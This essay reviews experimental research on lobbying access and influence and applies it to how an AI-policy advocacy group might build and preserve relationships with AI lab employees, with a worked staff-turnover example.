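Revenue data can't show whether a connection helps anyone get access to officials. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested this with an experiment in the summer of 2013. CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group seeking cosponsors for a bill to ban a chemical, emailed 191 congressional offices. It asked each for a meeting with about a dozen local members of the group, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The group described them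 as "active political donors" in 64 randomly chosen emails and as "concerned constituents" in the other 127.

| Who agreed to meet them | Described as donors | Described as constituents |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including those above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Emails that used the word "donors" led to better meetings, though not to more of them. Because the emails were otherwise identical, shared political views can't explain the difference. The numbers are small, however, with the top row comparing eight offices with three. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that size, but the exact ratio could easily have been different.

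The experiment is also weak evidence about friendship, because the offices were dealing with strangers. It shows that politicians give people who might be useful to them more time with senior people in their offices. An advocacy group has no campaign money to offer a lab researcher, and it would be unwise to offer any other money.

### Why access is not influence

Clients may keep paying a lobbyist who never changes a vote. They may want early news of a bill, or they may overestimate what the lobbyist achieves because they can't see what would have happened otherwise. A meeting is only a chance to persuade someone. Nine legislators cosponsored the bill during CREDO's campaign. They made up the same share of each group, and several of their offices had never answered the emails. Kalla and Broockman warned that nine was too few to show whether the better meetings had any effect.

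*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), the most direct test of influence, found none. It reports four experiments in two state legislatures with lobbyists who already had strong relationships there. In the first, a disabled veteran who had once been a legislative intern briefed randomly chosen legislators on bills to help veterans. He met 22 of the 24 assigned to him, yet those legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he was assigned to explain, compared with 16.3% in the comparison group. After adjustment, their rate was 1.2 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about four points, so he may have had a small positive effect but probably not a large one.

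A nonpartisan member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same information, and they cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues took this as a sign that legislators trust insiders more. But the staffer's bills happened to include more that were already popular, and adjusting for this cut the apparent gain to four percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. An earlier experiment with the same staffer did find a substantial effect. It is plausible that people listen to a colleague before an outside friend, which would favour helping lab employees make their own case, but this experiment alone doesn't prove it.

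The other three experiments were weaker tests. Lobbyists for colleges emailed research to about 200 legislators and asked for supportive tweets, which hardly anyone posted with or without the research. All four experiments also took place after most of the drafting was over, and lobbyists may have more influence before that.

Lobbying legislators at a restaurant may work better than lobbying them in their offices. In the experiment behind *Social Lobbying*, a firm asked some California legislators to meet at a restaurant and others to meet in their offices, and left a third group alone. According to Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, legislators in the restaurant group were over 25 percentage points more likely to support the policy publicly than those in either of the other groups. The office meetings made no apparent difference. Camp and colleagues report the effect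 from the same research as 12 points, and it is unclear why the figures differ. Even 12 points would be a large effect. But the lobbyist was asking for a social media post, which is a small commitment for a politician, and the restaurant meetings were least effective with legislators who disagreed with the group lobbying them.

Lobbyists may seldom meet people who disagree with them. Serlin and You (2025), in *Lobbying and Legislative Representation*, found that conservative groups tend to lobby legislators from conservative districts, who already have reason to vote their way. They estimated that lobbying has only a small effect on votes, but they too inferred contacts from donations, so they may have missed some of the lobbying that mattered. Legislators who were lobbied more on an issue tended to be more effective at advancing bills on it. This fits a theory that lobbyists mostly help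 their allies get things done, but it could also mean that lobbyists seek out effective legislators.

This probably describes lab engagement well. The researchers who talk to Encode are likely to be worried about AI already, so a group that counts those who sign as people it persuaded is overclaiming. It may still deserve credit if it told them about a vote in time, found them a lawyer or introduced them to colleagues who felt the same way. How much lobbying changes which policies governments adopt remains an open question, according to Bombardini and Trebbi's *Empirical Models of Lobbying*.

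### A hypothetical example: losing one staff member

Suppose an advocacy group has 40 contacts at labs. Thirty of them know only one person at the group, Maria, and the other ten know several of her colleagues. Then Maria takes a job elsewhere.

If nobody has prepared for this, the group loses 30 of its 40 contacts, or 75%. Now suppose that a colleague, Tom, already knows 15 of Maria's 30. The group loses the other 15, or 37.5%, and keeps 25 contacts instead of ten. Maria could also spend her last weeks making introductions. If that saves a third of the contacts only she knew, the losses are smaller in both cases:

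| | No introductions | Introductions save a third |
|---|---|---|
| Only Maria knows the thirty | 30 lost (75%) | 20 lost (50%) |
| Tom knows fifteen of them | 15 lost (37.5%) | 10 lost (25%) |

If Tom knows half of Maria's contacts, the loss in each column is halved. Introducing him to them in advance is also easier than doing it in a hurry, which might be necessary if Maria is fired, falls ill or leaves on bad terms.

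The benefit is slightly smaller over time because Tom may leave too. Suppose each has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the other. A contact who knows only Maria then has a 20% chance of losing touch with the group that year, and a contact who knows both has a 4% chance. Without any introductions, the group should expect to lose six of the thirty contacts a year if only Maria knows them, and 3.6 if Tom also knows half. Tom is much less of a safeguard if a funding cut or an office quarrel would drive both out.

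Counting contacts also treats them as equal. If Tom knows 15 junior engineers and only Maria knows the executive who decides whether to support an audit law, the group could keep 25 contacts and still lose most of its influence if Maria left. It should share its most important relationships first. Those may be the hardest to share, because a senior contact who trusts Maria may not want anyone else to know about their conversations, so she should ask the contact before bringing Tom in.

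Sharing contacts does not prevent the kind of loss that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues measured. If ten of the 40 contacts leave their labs, Maria and Tom both lose those ten as insiders. Knowing more than one person on each important team protects against this. Encode wants its lab-engagement work to compound, which requires relationships to last when people leave either Encode or the labs.

### How lab employees differ from legislators

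Legislators meet lobbyists as part of their job, but a lab employee may lose their job for talking to outsiders, as Mikita Balesni says happened to him. An advocate can therefore learn more from a researcher's willingness to meet than from a senator's. None of the lobbying studies had to account for such a risk to the person granting access.

Legislators vote publicly, but most lab employees have no formal say in whether their company releases a model or backs a bill. They have to persuade someone who does, so an advocate's influence can weaken at this extra step, which the lobbying studies don't cover. However, employees can pressure their company by threatening to resign together, while a senator's threat to resign would seldom have the same effect.

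A senator who leaves office loses the vote that made the connection valuable, whereas a researcher who leaves a lab can no longer raise concerns at staff meetings but may be freer to speak in public, as William Saunders was. The 24% fall in lobbyists' revenue may be a reasonable warning of what happens to private persuasion when a contact leaves, though the contact may become more useful for testimony.

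A lobbyist may understand a bill better than the legislator voting on it, but a lab researcher usually understands the model better than the advocate does. Advocates can offer knowledge of politics, such as which committee is about to meet and what its members misunderstand. That could make expertise more valuable in lab engagement than the modest premium for specialists suggests, at least for advocates who know something researchers don't.

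No law requires labs or advocacy groups to record their conversations, so nobody can repeat the revenue studies with lab data. A group could run its own experiment by inviting half its contacts to lunch and emailing the rest, but with only 40 contacts it would learn little. If the two halves succeeded at the same rates as CREDO's two groups did in meeting a legislator or chief of staff, there would be an average of 2.5 successes among the 20 people in one half and 0.5 among the 20 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. Several groups would have to pool their results, with their contacts' consent.
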